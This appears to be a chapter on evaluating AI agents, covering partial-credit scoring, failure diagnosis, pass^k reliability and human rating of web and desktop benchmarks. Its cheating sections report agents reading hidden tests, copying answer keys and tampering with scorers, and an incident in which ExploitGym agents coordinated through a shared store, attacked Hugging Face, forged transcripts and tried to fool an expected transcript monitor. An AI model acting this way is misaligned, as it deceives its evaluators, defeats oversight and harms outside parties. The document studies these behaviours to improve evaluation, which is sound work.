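The partial score is the average of all task scores, and the binary score is the percentage of tasks that received full credit. The two scores differ widely on OSWorld 2.0. Agents marked "batched" in the table could send several actions at once, while the others sent one at a time.

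| Model | Actions | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 earned more than half of the available credit but finished only about a fifth of the tasks. Someone who saw only its partial score could greatly overestimate how much work it can take over. The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks when both used batched actions. Batching raised Opus 4.7's binary score from 13.9% to 18.2% but hardly changed its partial score.

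Using more computation had a similar effect. GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per task, and Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000. Opus's partial score was only about five points higher, but it finished over 50% more tasks. The researchers conclude that its main advantage was turning partial progress into finished work.

The gap was widest on long tasks. None of the plotted models finished a task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores remained high. This is partly because complete success requires passing every checkpoint, and a task with more checkpoints has more places to fail.

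WebArena-Pro shows a smaller gap with stronger agents. GPT 6.1 Sol finished 62.3% of tasks with a partial score of 75.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 finished the same share with a partial score of 73.5%. Kimi 3.1 Pro had a higher partial score than Opus, 73.8%, but finished fewer tasks, 60.7%. Differences this small are weak evidence of which agent is better, but they show that partial credit can change the order of agents even near the top of a ranking.

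### OSWorld-Pro and progress step by step

Checkpoints on the final state can miss progress that leaves no trace there. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the subgoals an agent completes along the way instead. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. An agent has to complete the earlier subgoals before it can attempt the later ones.

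The tasks fall into three groups. In 117 tasks, agents use applications that other benchmarks rarely include. Another 109 require coordination among at least four applications, and the other 79 test whether agents can cope with unfamiliar versions of Linux and its graphical interfaces. A language model divided each task into subgoals, and people then inspected and corrected the results. They left out tasks whose subgoals were unrelated, such as opening a video and then a document.

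Annotators assigned four labels to each step of recorded runs, 67,264 in total. Step nine of the hotel run, where the agent chose the non-refundable rate, illustrates the scheme.

| Label | Question | Step nine of the hotel run |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | Which subgoal was the agent working on? | Select a refundable rate |
| Feasible | Could the agent complete that subgoal here? | Yes, if the hotel offered one |
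| Progress | Did the step move the agent closer to it? | No |
| Completed | Did the step finish it? | No |

Annotators judged progress and completion only for feasible subgoals. Some were infeasible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. Wang and colleagues kept these because agents encounter similar obstacles in real work, and the labels show how long an agent persists before giving up.

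A subgoal counts as completed if any step completed it. This credits progress in a run that later fails, but it could also credit work that the agent later undid. If an agent selected the right rate and then changed it by mistake before paying, the subgoal would still count. Checking the final reservation would catch the error.

Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this benchmark, which means it completed every feasible subgoal in that share of tasks, according to a model judge. This score gives no credit for partly completed tasks, even though the benchmark emphasizes partial progress. The agent completed 85.6% of all feasible subgoals, which is the equivalent of a partial-credit score.

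The comparison figure of 83.4% is a success rate on the original OSWorld, where scripts check the final state of each task. The model is identified as Opus 5 in the paper's summary, but only as "the top Opus model" in its results section. The gap between 75.7% and 83.4% doesn't measure the effect of judging the path, because the tasks are different too. OSWorld-Pro tasks use an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld.

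| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% | 7.3 | 22.5 |
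| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

GPT-5.6-Sol completed more subgoals than Opus 5 but finished slightly fewer tasks. Both left about a quarter of the tasks incomplete, so the difference in subgoals must come mainly from those tasks. If the incomplete tasks were of typical length, Opus 5 missed roughly 60% of the feasible subgoals in them and GPT-5.6-Sol missed about 27%. Partial scores are useful here because they show this difference, while the two agents finished almost the same number of tasks.

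The step counts show differences that a score for the result would not. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each infeasible subgoal, while Sonnet 5 spent almost 40. In one run, Opus 5 took 59 steps unrelated to the goal but eventually completed every subgoal. The labels also help developers find specific weaknesses. Among steps aimed at feasible subgoals, 89% of Opus 5's clicks made progress, compared with 39% of MiniMax M3's. MiniMax M3 often missed the button it was trying to click.

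### Finding the decisive failure

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. An agent may make many mistakes in a failed run, some harmless and others resulting from an earlier one. To explain the failure, a rater has to find the mistake that caused it.

Dong and colleagues set out a procedure for classifying failures in their audit of 150 recorded ones. The rater first checks that the agent really failed, so that faulty scripts and broken tasks don't count against it. The rater then looks for the earliest mistake that made the run fail, even if a later one is more noticeable, and assigns it to one of three tiers.

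| Tier | What went wrong | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and specification | Broke a condition of the task (18), repeated a plan without finding an alternative (20), relied on a feature that didn't exist (5) | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | Selected the wrong control or location (9), gave a tool the wrong input (6), lost earlier information (2) | 17 | 13.9% |
| Verification and feedback | Repeated an action that had no effect (36), stopped too early (8), missed or botched a check (4) | 48 | 39.3% |
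| Other or ambiguous | Outside the three tiers (6), or not enough evidence to choose one (8) | 14 | 11.5% |

The percentages are shares of the 122 genuine failures, not of all 150 runs. The most common mistake was repeating an action even though nothing had changed. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

Repetition belongs in the planning tier if the agent can't think of another approach, and in the verification tier if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action had no effect. To tell these apart, a rater has to read the agent's written reasons as well as look at the screenshots, and those reasons may be unreliable.

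The hotel run has the same problem. Its decisive failure is the choice of rate, because it came before the payment and already broke one of the user's conditions. This is a planning failure if the agent forgot that the room should be refundable, and an execution failure if it meant to choose the refundable rate but clicked the wrong row. The later calendar error gets no label under this procedure, although a developer would want to fix it too. Raters who need a full list of faults should record each one and mark the earliest as decisive.

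These shares are approximate. The audit's two model judges agreed only moderately on the diagnoses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.71 on whether the agent had failed. The sample also consists mostly of short tasks.

Evidence from longer tasks supports the same conclusion for strong agents. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents seldom failed for lack of basic skill with the interface or with code. More often, they lost track of a condition, missed new information or didn't check the result. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them made up less than 7% of their activity. Weaker agents can still fail at execution, as MiniMax M3's poor clicking in OSWorld-Pro shows.

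The same researchers used a simpler set of labels for known difficulties, such as a message that changes the task partway through. They recorded whether the agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it. The last label is useful because an agent that fails at the start of a task provides no evidence of how it would have handled the rest.

### Reliability across runs

An average partial score does not distinguish partial success within runs from unreliable success across runs. One agent could average 0.75 by meeting three quarters of the requirements in every run, and another by meeting all of them in three runs out of four and none in the fourth. The all-or-nothing success rate is 0% for the first agent and 75% for the second.

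For repeated use, the relevant measure is pass^k, which first appeared with τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of the same task. If an agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ recorded runs, researchers estimate it by calculating the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose researchers run the hotel task eight times from the same starting state, and the agent meets every requirement in six of the runs. Its success rate is 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes:

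$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{6}{4} \Big/ \binom{8}{4} = \frac{15}{70} \approx 21\%$$

Raising the success rate to the fourth power gives a higher figure, 32%. On average, this overestimates the chance of repeated success because it treats the rate observed in a small sample as the true rate.

Pass@k, which is easily confused with pass^k, usually means the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 100%, because any group of four must include at least two successes. This may be the right measure when someone can check several attempts and keep the best, but it is misleading for an agent that pays for a hotel on every attempt. *AgencyBench* instead uses pass@k for the share of tasks that reach the 60% threshold within $k$ rounds of feedback.

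Researchers score a whole benchmark by calculating pass^k for each task and averaging the results. Agents with the same success rate can get different scores. Suppose two agents attempt each of four tasks eight times. One always succeeds on three of the tasks and never on the fourth, while the other succeeds in six of the eight runs on every task. Both have a success rate of 75%, but the first has a pass^4 of 75% and the second has a pass^4 of 21%. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check the second agent's work on every task.

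Estimates from a few runs of a single task are very uncertain. Six successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 97%, so pass^k is more informative when averaged over many tasks. This is a lot of work for human raters, who must give 800 verdicts for a benchmark of 100 tasks with eight runs each. Kerboua and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would strengthen their comparisons.

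The right value of $k$ depends on how often someone will use the agent without checking its work. An agent that succeeds in 99% of hotel bookings has a 67% chance of making 40 bookings without a failure ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$).

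## Reading the record for shortcuts and cheating

A run can leave every record exactly as the user wanted and still be an invalid success. Suppose the designers of a sandbox version of the Lisbon task left a file with the expected reservation where the agent could open it. The agent could copy the hotel and rate from the file and make a correct booking, but the run would be no evidence that the agent can find a suitable room.

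An agent can get an invalid success by finding the answer key, by tampering with the scorer so that it records a pass regardless of the work, or by getting a real result with a forbidden method. For instance, if no suitable room cost less than €300, the agent might book one for €279 with a discount code reserved for hotel staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. This definition covers all three cases. A script that compares only final states would pass all these runs, so someone has to read the record of what the agent did.

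### From a suspicious run to a verdict

Reviewers usually start with runs that look too good or too easy, though such signs don't prove cheating. For example, the agent may have finished a hard task in very few steps, opened a file outside its working folder, or written a program that runs faster than any real solution could.

The reviewer next has to find the decisive step, for example by tracing the submitted answer back to the first place it appears in the trajectory. If the answer develops gradually, through calculations and failed attempts, the agent probably worked it out. If it first appears complete in a file or on a web page, the reviewer has to check whether the task allowed the agent to use that source.

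In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the judgment into three questions. Did the test make a shortcut available? Did the agent use it? Did the scorer credit the result, so that the score overstates the ability the test was supposed to measure? They look for answers in the task description, the trajectory, the submitted work and the scorer's output.

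In one case, an agent had to repair a fault in Ansible, an open-source program. The developers' finished repair and the hidden tests were in the agent's container. The agent ran the hidden tests and confirmed that its files were identical to the developers' versions. An automatic filter flagged a different action in the same run, but that action was part of a script the agent had written to check its own work. Reviewers had to read the surrounding steps to tell which of the two actions mattered.

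The answers to the three questions can combine in unexpected ways.

| What the record shows | Did the agent use a shortcut? | Is the score misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read a hidden file, but nothing from it reached the submission | Yes | No |
| The agent copied hidden answers and got no credit | Yes | No |
| The expected values were readable, but the agent wrote a genuine solution | No | No |
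| The agent submitted a published solution to a problem it was supposed to solve by searching | Yes | Yes |
| The agent submitted nothing and got full marks | No | Yes |

The last row is a real case from WildClawBench. An agent had to summarise a book chapter, but it read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, yet the scorer gave it a perfect score. That score is worthless even though the agent didn't cheat.

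The first two rows don't affect the score, but a developer deciding whether to trust the agent with private files would want to know about them.

The reviewer then decides how to count the run. It makes sense to fail the run if the agent deliberately took a forbidden shortcut. Discarding it makes more sense if the environment exposed the answer to the agent, because nobody can tell what the agent would have done otherwise. If the method was allowed, or the shortcut made no difference, the run still counts as a success. Closing the shortcut and running the task again is the most informative remedy, but it takes more work and may not be possible on a live site.

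### Clever methods and unclear rules

Many shortcuts are ordinary actions. Shao and colleagues built a timing test that ran a program on the same inputs in a warm-up phase and again in the measured phase. An agent stored the results during the warm-up, so the measured phase only looked them up, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Programmers often store results this way, and it helps users who repeat the same calculation. The time is misleading only because the test was supposed to measure the calculation itself.

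A case from Terminal-Bench is harder to classify. The agent had to write a program that fights other programs in a game called CoreWars. Its program tried two strategies in the early rounds, recorded which one won and used that one for the rest. Shao and colleagues count this as exploiting the test, because the task was to design one robust fighter and the program relied on facing the same opponent for 100 rounds. Someone who had read only the rules of the game could reasonably call it good play.

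Reviewers can avoid some of these disputes by recording two verdicts, one on whether the agent broke a rule and one on whether the score still measures what it should. An agent that edits a file outside the permitted area has broken a rule, but Shao and colleagues call its score misleading only if the edit inflated it. An agent that finds the answer in a public paper may have broken no rule, even if its score no longer measures what it should. The staff discount code breaks the hotel's rules even though the user's request doesn't mention discounts, whereas a code from the hotel's public newsletter would be a good find.

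Test designers can settle more of these questions in advance by stating which sources and methods the agent may use. METR believes that both the general prompt and the exact task instructions can also influence how often a model cheats.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

How a reviewer counts these runs can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. In June 2026, METR published its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the agent can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from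 a few minutes to a day.

METR detected cheating at a higher rate in one model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had access to the model's raw written reasoning, but its post doesn't explain how reviewers searched the runs or settled doubtful cases.

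| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with $s = 3$ honest successes, $f = 3$ honest failures and $c = 4$ cheating attempts. Its success rate is then one of the following:

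$$\frac{s}{s+f+c} = 30\% \qquad \frac{s}{s+f} = 50\% \qquad \frac{s+c}{s+f+c} = 70\%$$

Cheating counts as failure in the first rate, is excluded from the second and counts as success in the third. Tasks of this length are beyond the agent's 50% horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and within it under the third.

Each rule also assumes something about what the model could have done honestly. Counting the attempts as failures gives no credit for tasks the model might have solved if it had tried, so 11.3 hours could underestimate its ability. The estimate could also be too high, because cheating the reviewers missed still counts as success. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that the model could have solved all of those tasks, which seems far too generous.

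Discarding runs where the model cheated can skew the evidence, because it removes data from the tasks that prompted the cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

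The standard rule is still the most sensible default for a published success rate, because users want agents that do the task as asked. But a single number would have hidden the problem here, so readers also need to know how many runs the reviewers reclassified and how much the result depends on those runs.

### How common the shortcuts are

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, using a model judge to apply their three questions. Misleading scores were most common on Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, where they affected 331 of the 494 passing runs (67.0%), mostly because the agent found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. The two models tested had similar rates, 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6. Runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for the others.

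The audit's other headline figure is for AutoLab, a benchmark for research and engineering tasks, where it reports problems in 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%). That is the share of tasks where a shortcut existed, and in several of them the agent ignored it and wrote a genuine solution. Rates on the other benchmarks ranged from zero to 21.7%, and some of those samples contained only runs that already looked suspicious.

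Researchers can also audit a benchmark for shortcuts before any agent takes them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to search a benchmark for flaws and then tries to earn the highest score without doing the tasks. It produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks tested, with near-perfect scores on nine, including WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. It reported 219 distinct flaws in total, including some that left the correct answers within the agent's reach and others that let the agent alter the results the scorer relied on.

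BenchJack shows what an agent could do on those benchmarks if it looked for an exploit. It doesn't show that published scores come from cheating, so a reviewer still has to read the runs to learn whether an agent used an exploit. Some agents have. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version history. Counting those as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

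Repairs worked well only on some benchmarks. A coding agent patched the flaws, and BenchJack then attacked the repaired version. The original exploits nearly always stopped working, but in most cases BenchJack found new ones. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, three rounds of repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no more exploits on those two, but a stronger agent might. Patches were easy to get around where the agent and the scorer share a working environment. To fix this, the designers would have to separate the two.

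### Searching, sampling and reading

Runs are hard to read because their transcripts, the written form of trajectories, are long. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it generates thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it infeasible to check every transcript for cheating by hand, so it built a system in which language models review them first.

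Several tools now support this work. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out a procedure for using its open-source tool, and the research organisation Transluce has released another, called Docent. Reviewers can also use these tools to find faults unrelated to cheating. Docent, for example, revealed that agents on one benchmark were calling software packages that weren't installed. In a case study of 6,390 transcripts, AISI found refusals, faulty tool use and typical ways the models failed.

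Searching the record helps reviewers find more examples of something they already know about, such as access to a certain file. It misses methods that nobody thought to search for, so reviewers need to read a random sample of runs to estimate how common cheating is. Even if 100 randomly chosen runs contain no cheating, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

Automatic reviewers also miss cases. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the judge used by Shao and colleagues found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two genuine ones. The judge is accurate enough to help choose which runs to read, but a count based on its results would be too low. When the stakes are high and the number of runs is manageable, people can review all of them. After one of its test agents submitted malicious code to a real public project, AISI reviewed all 122 runs in the evaluation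 using both automated scanning and expert reading.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The reviewers who studied a July 2026 incident at OpenAI had more material to examine than almost any others. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieves a "flag", data proving that it got in. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared software store. Roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

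*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. A person would need roughly 50 hours to read a single million-token transcript.

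The agents had soon worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything, and as far as the investigators know, the scorer would have accepted those flags. But the agents' reasoning shows that they expected a stricter check, in which a model would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. They spent much of their later effort trying to fool this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

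The investigators first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. They substantially revised their report after obtaining a broader set, which contained every ExploitGym transcript that matched a search for the message board's address. To test whether this set was complete, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

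Wijk and colleagues couldn't read most of the records themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and then checked selected passages by hand. The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They still think they couldn't have completed an investigation of this size in the time without it.

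The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had altered the record so that it showed one command while the system ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot. Keeping logs on a separate machine that the agent can't reach would help expose one.

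### How far to trust the agent's stated reasoning

The written reasoning was among the most useful evidence in the investigation because the agents often stated the purpose of their actions in it. One agent wrote, "Could strategically manipulate trajectory evidence?" At least 20% of the agents in the set expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer and never to deceive people, which their actions alone would not have established.

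Such a statement is strong evidence when the actions match it. An innocent explanation, or silence, is much weaker evidence, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. Wang and colleagues cite this problem as one reason not to rely on reading transcripts after the fact. They also mention a case Anthropic reported in which a model deleted its exploit after using it.

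This evidence is also less useful if developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, because the model may learn to leave it out and cheat anyway. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the written reasoning and finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If later models appear much better behaved, METR would worry that they had only become better at avoiding detection.

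## How human rating is run and how far raters agree

People who read agents' runs catch errors that scripts miss, but two careful raters may still disagree about the same run. Sometimes one of them has overlooked something. Often they disagree because the task was vague or nobody recorded the conditions under which the agent ran.

In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in WebVoyager, the live-web benchmark behind the 2025 claims of almost 90% success. Two annotators independently checked all 643 tasks, and the team examined how other developers had used them. They found 11 shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how developers had run and scored them. The researchers then built a revised benchmark of 535 tasks. OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 68.6% of these, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager.

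### Writing tasks and success criteria

A sound procedure defines success on each task in writing before any agent runs. Many WebVoyager tasks were too vague to allow such a definition.

| Original task | Problem | Revised task |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini and at least four stars | Names no website | The same, using allrecipes.com |
| Book a highly rated hotel near the Louvre for 3 to 5 March 2024 | "Book" could mean paying for a room or only finding one | Find such a hotel on Booking.com |
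| Search for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024 | The dates have passed | The same, from 20 to 24 days after the run |
| Search for locksmiths in Texas City that are open now but not 24 hours a day | The answer depends on the time of the run | The same, but open at 10 am |
| Find the men's 100 m world record | A model may already know the answer | Removed |

About 15% of the original tasks were as easy as the last one. The researchers removed tasks that didn't need a web agent and added harder ones, such as finding information about Adobe's next earnings target in one of its press releases.

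Some ambiguity remains after the rewording. The revised Louvre task still specifies a "highly rated" hotel, and a locksmith who opens at 10 am on Tuesday may be closed on Sunday. Akkil and colleagues therefore give raters separate guidelines for each task that list acceptable variations of the answer and the interactions required for success. Without such guidelines, one rater might pass an agent that searched for the latest preprints on quantum computing, while another might expect the agent to name one.

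For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues had annotators score the clarity and safety of each goal from 1 to 5 and skip any that scored below 5. Good agreement on the remaining runs is therefore weak evidence that raters would agree on vaguer requests.

### Dates, location and interruptions

More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contained fixed dates, which developers had to move into the future. Few explained how they did this. Agent-E's developers added eight months. The size of the shift affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time. In the revised benchmark, a script calculates the dates at the start of each run, so every agent books about equally far ahead.

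Websites also change with the visitor's location. The sports site ESPN may leave ice hockey off its home page in some countries, Amazon changes its language, and European visitors often have to dismiss a cookie notice. Akkil and colleagues recommend running all agents from an internet address in the United States. Other countries would work equally well for comparing agents, as long as everyone used the same one and reported it.

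Live sites also interrupt agents with CAPTCHAs, limits on the number of requests, and outages. Some developers counted these as failures, and most didn't report what they did. The revised benchmark has three rules:

- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a website that the task requires.
- The researchers may repeat a run only if something outside the agent clearly caused the failure.
- They may not repeat a run because the agent reasoned badly, clicked the wrong thing or crashed.

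These rules keep a site's defences from counting against the agent. They are less suitable for someone who wants an agent to work unattended overnight, since a CAPTCHA would stop it. Reporting the number of interventions and retries next to the success rate would help readers judge both the agent's ability and how well it would work unattended.

For each run, the researchers recorded a video, the time taken and the agent's final answer. Operator's runs lasted from 29 seconds to almost 23 minutes.

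### Showing raters the evidence and collecting labels

Raters need a record they can follow without having to work out what each action was. Lù and colleagues built an interface that highlights the element the agent acted on in each screenshot. Wang and colleagues drew each action on the screenshot, because an instruction to click at coordinates (125, 61) means little by itself.

Leaving out screenshots can change the verdict. When Dong and colleagues withheld them from two model judges, the first changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and the second changed 13. Without screenshots, the first judge found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the second found 6 instead of 10. The researchers didn't repeat this test with people, but a human rater would have lost the same evidence.

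Before labelling begins, raters should practise on runs that won't count. Dong and colleagues set aside eight runs to refine their written definitions and excluded those runs from the results. Each rater should then label alone. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues first had experienced reviewers comment on an annotator's finished labels. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes but struggled to give complete feedback on such long runs. Wang and colleagues therefore had each reviewer label the whole run before seeing the annotator's work. The software then highlighted where the two sets of labels differed.

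Researchers resolve disagreements in several ways. In Online-Mind2Web, at least two people labelled every run and a third settled any conflict. Lù and colleagues had their experts discuss unclear runs until they agreed on a label. In OSWorld-Pro, a reviewer who disagreed with more than 5% of the steps sent the task back for rework.

Discussing a disagreement works well when one rater has seen something the other missed, such as a wrong date in the calendar. It works less well for matters of judgment, where the more confident rater may prevail. A third rater's vote avoids that pressure but doesn't show whether the task needs rewriting. Whichever method they choose, researchers should keep the original labels, because agreement measured after a discussion overstates how much the raters originally agreed.

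Finally, the researchers should publish the exact tasks, any exclusions, the run conditions, the recordings and the labels. Exclusions need particular care. The developers of the agent Browser Use left out 55 WebVoyager tasks as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues found many were merely difficult. Another developer, Skyvern, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. When a task really has become impossible, Akkil and colleagues recommend removing it for everyone and recalculating the earlier scores.

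### Why re-checking only failures inflates a score

To save labour, some developers let a model judge the runs and have people correct its mistakes. Browser Use's developers had their automatic evaluator label runs as successes, failures or unknown, then reviewed only the failures and unknowns. They reported a success rate of 89%.

Suppose an agent makes $N$ runs. The evaluator correctly passes $TP$ of them, wrongly passes $FP$ and wrongly fails $FN$. If people then review every recorded failure and make no mistakes, the corrected score is:

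$$\frac{TP + FP + FN}{N} = \underbrace{\frac{TP + FN}{N}}_{\text{true success rate}} + \frac{FP}{N}$$

When reviewers check only the runs recorded as failures, they restore the successes that the evaluator missed but leave its false positives in place. This can make the score less accurate. For example, an agent might succeed in 60 of 100 runs. The evaluator passes 50 of these and ten failed runs, so it reports the correct rate of 60%. Reviewers then check the 40 recorded failures and restore the ten missed successes. This corrects half of the evaluator's mistakes but raises the score to 70%.

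The evaluator in this example disagrees with people on 20% of runs, the low end of the 20% to 40% range that Akkil and colleagues cite for automatic evaluators on WebVoyager. Reviewing a random sample of the recorded successes would fix much of the problem. If a tenth of the sample were failures, the researchers could reduce the success count by about a tenth.

### Operator's 68.6% and 87%

Chance can't explain the gap between the two results for Operator. With 535 tasks, the 95% interval around 68.6% is roughly 65% to 72%. But the two evaluations used different tasks and procedures, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it judged its runs or how many tasks it removed.

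A rough calculation shows how much the choice of tasks could matter. Suppose Operator would have passed all of the easy tasks, about 15% of the original set, and failed all of the more demanding ones, about 10% of the revised set. Its success rate on the remaining tasks would then be $0.686 / 0.90 \approx 76\%$, and on the original mix it would be:

$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.762 \approx 80\%$$

If OpenAI also removed 55 tasks, as Browser Use's developers did, and Operator would have failed all of them, its score would rise to $0.798 \times 643/588 \approx 87\%$. These assumptions are deliberately extreme, so the true effect is probably smaller, but removing tasks could account for the whole gap even if all of OpenAI's verdicts were correct.

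Other differences could have lowered the score. In the revised benchmark, an agent fails if it completes the task on a different website, whereas the original allowed it to fall back on a search engine. The raters' guidelines may have been stricter than OpenAI's. The websites, or Operator itself, may have changed between the two tests. The rules on CAPTCHAs and retries tend to raise the score, since they give the agent another chance.

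Operator's success rate also varied widely between sites. It completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, the true rate for Booking.com could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 51%. Even 51% would be low for an agent that OpenAI promoted partly for such errands. Both organisations had an interest in the outcome, because OpenAI was testing its own product and Emergence AI, which employs most of the people who revised the benchmark, develops Agent-E.

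### Human-rated results on Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues had people judge six agents on the same 300 tasks, which makes the agents' scores easier to compare. The raters worked from the task description, the agent's actions and the screenshots. The table also gives the WebVoyager scores that developers reported for three of the agents.

| Agent | Human-rated success on Online-Mind2Web | Developer's score on WebVoyager |
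|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 87% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 89% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 73.2% |

Browser Use scored slightly higher than Operator in their developers' tests, but 31 points lower when a single team rated both. The lack of review of Browser Use's recorded successes may explain part of that reversal. Xue and colleagues also point to its use of WebVoyager's automatic evaluation, which often treated false claims in an agent's final response as true. But Agent-E's score fell by 45 points even though its developers had rated every run by hand, so the harder tasks must explain much of the decline.

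The four weakest agents are within eight tasks of each other, too close to rank. Operator completed 15 more tasks than Claude Computer Use 3.7 overall, but Claude did better on the easy tasks, which Xue and colleagues defined as those that took a person at most five steps. Claude succeeded on 90.4% of these 83 tasks and Operator on 83.1%.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because raters who hardly look at the runs will still agree often if most runs fail. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

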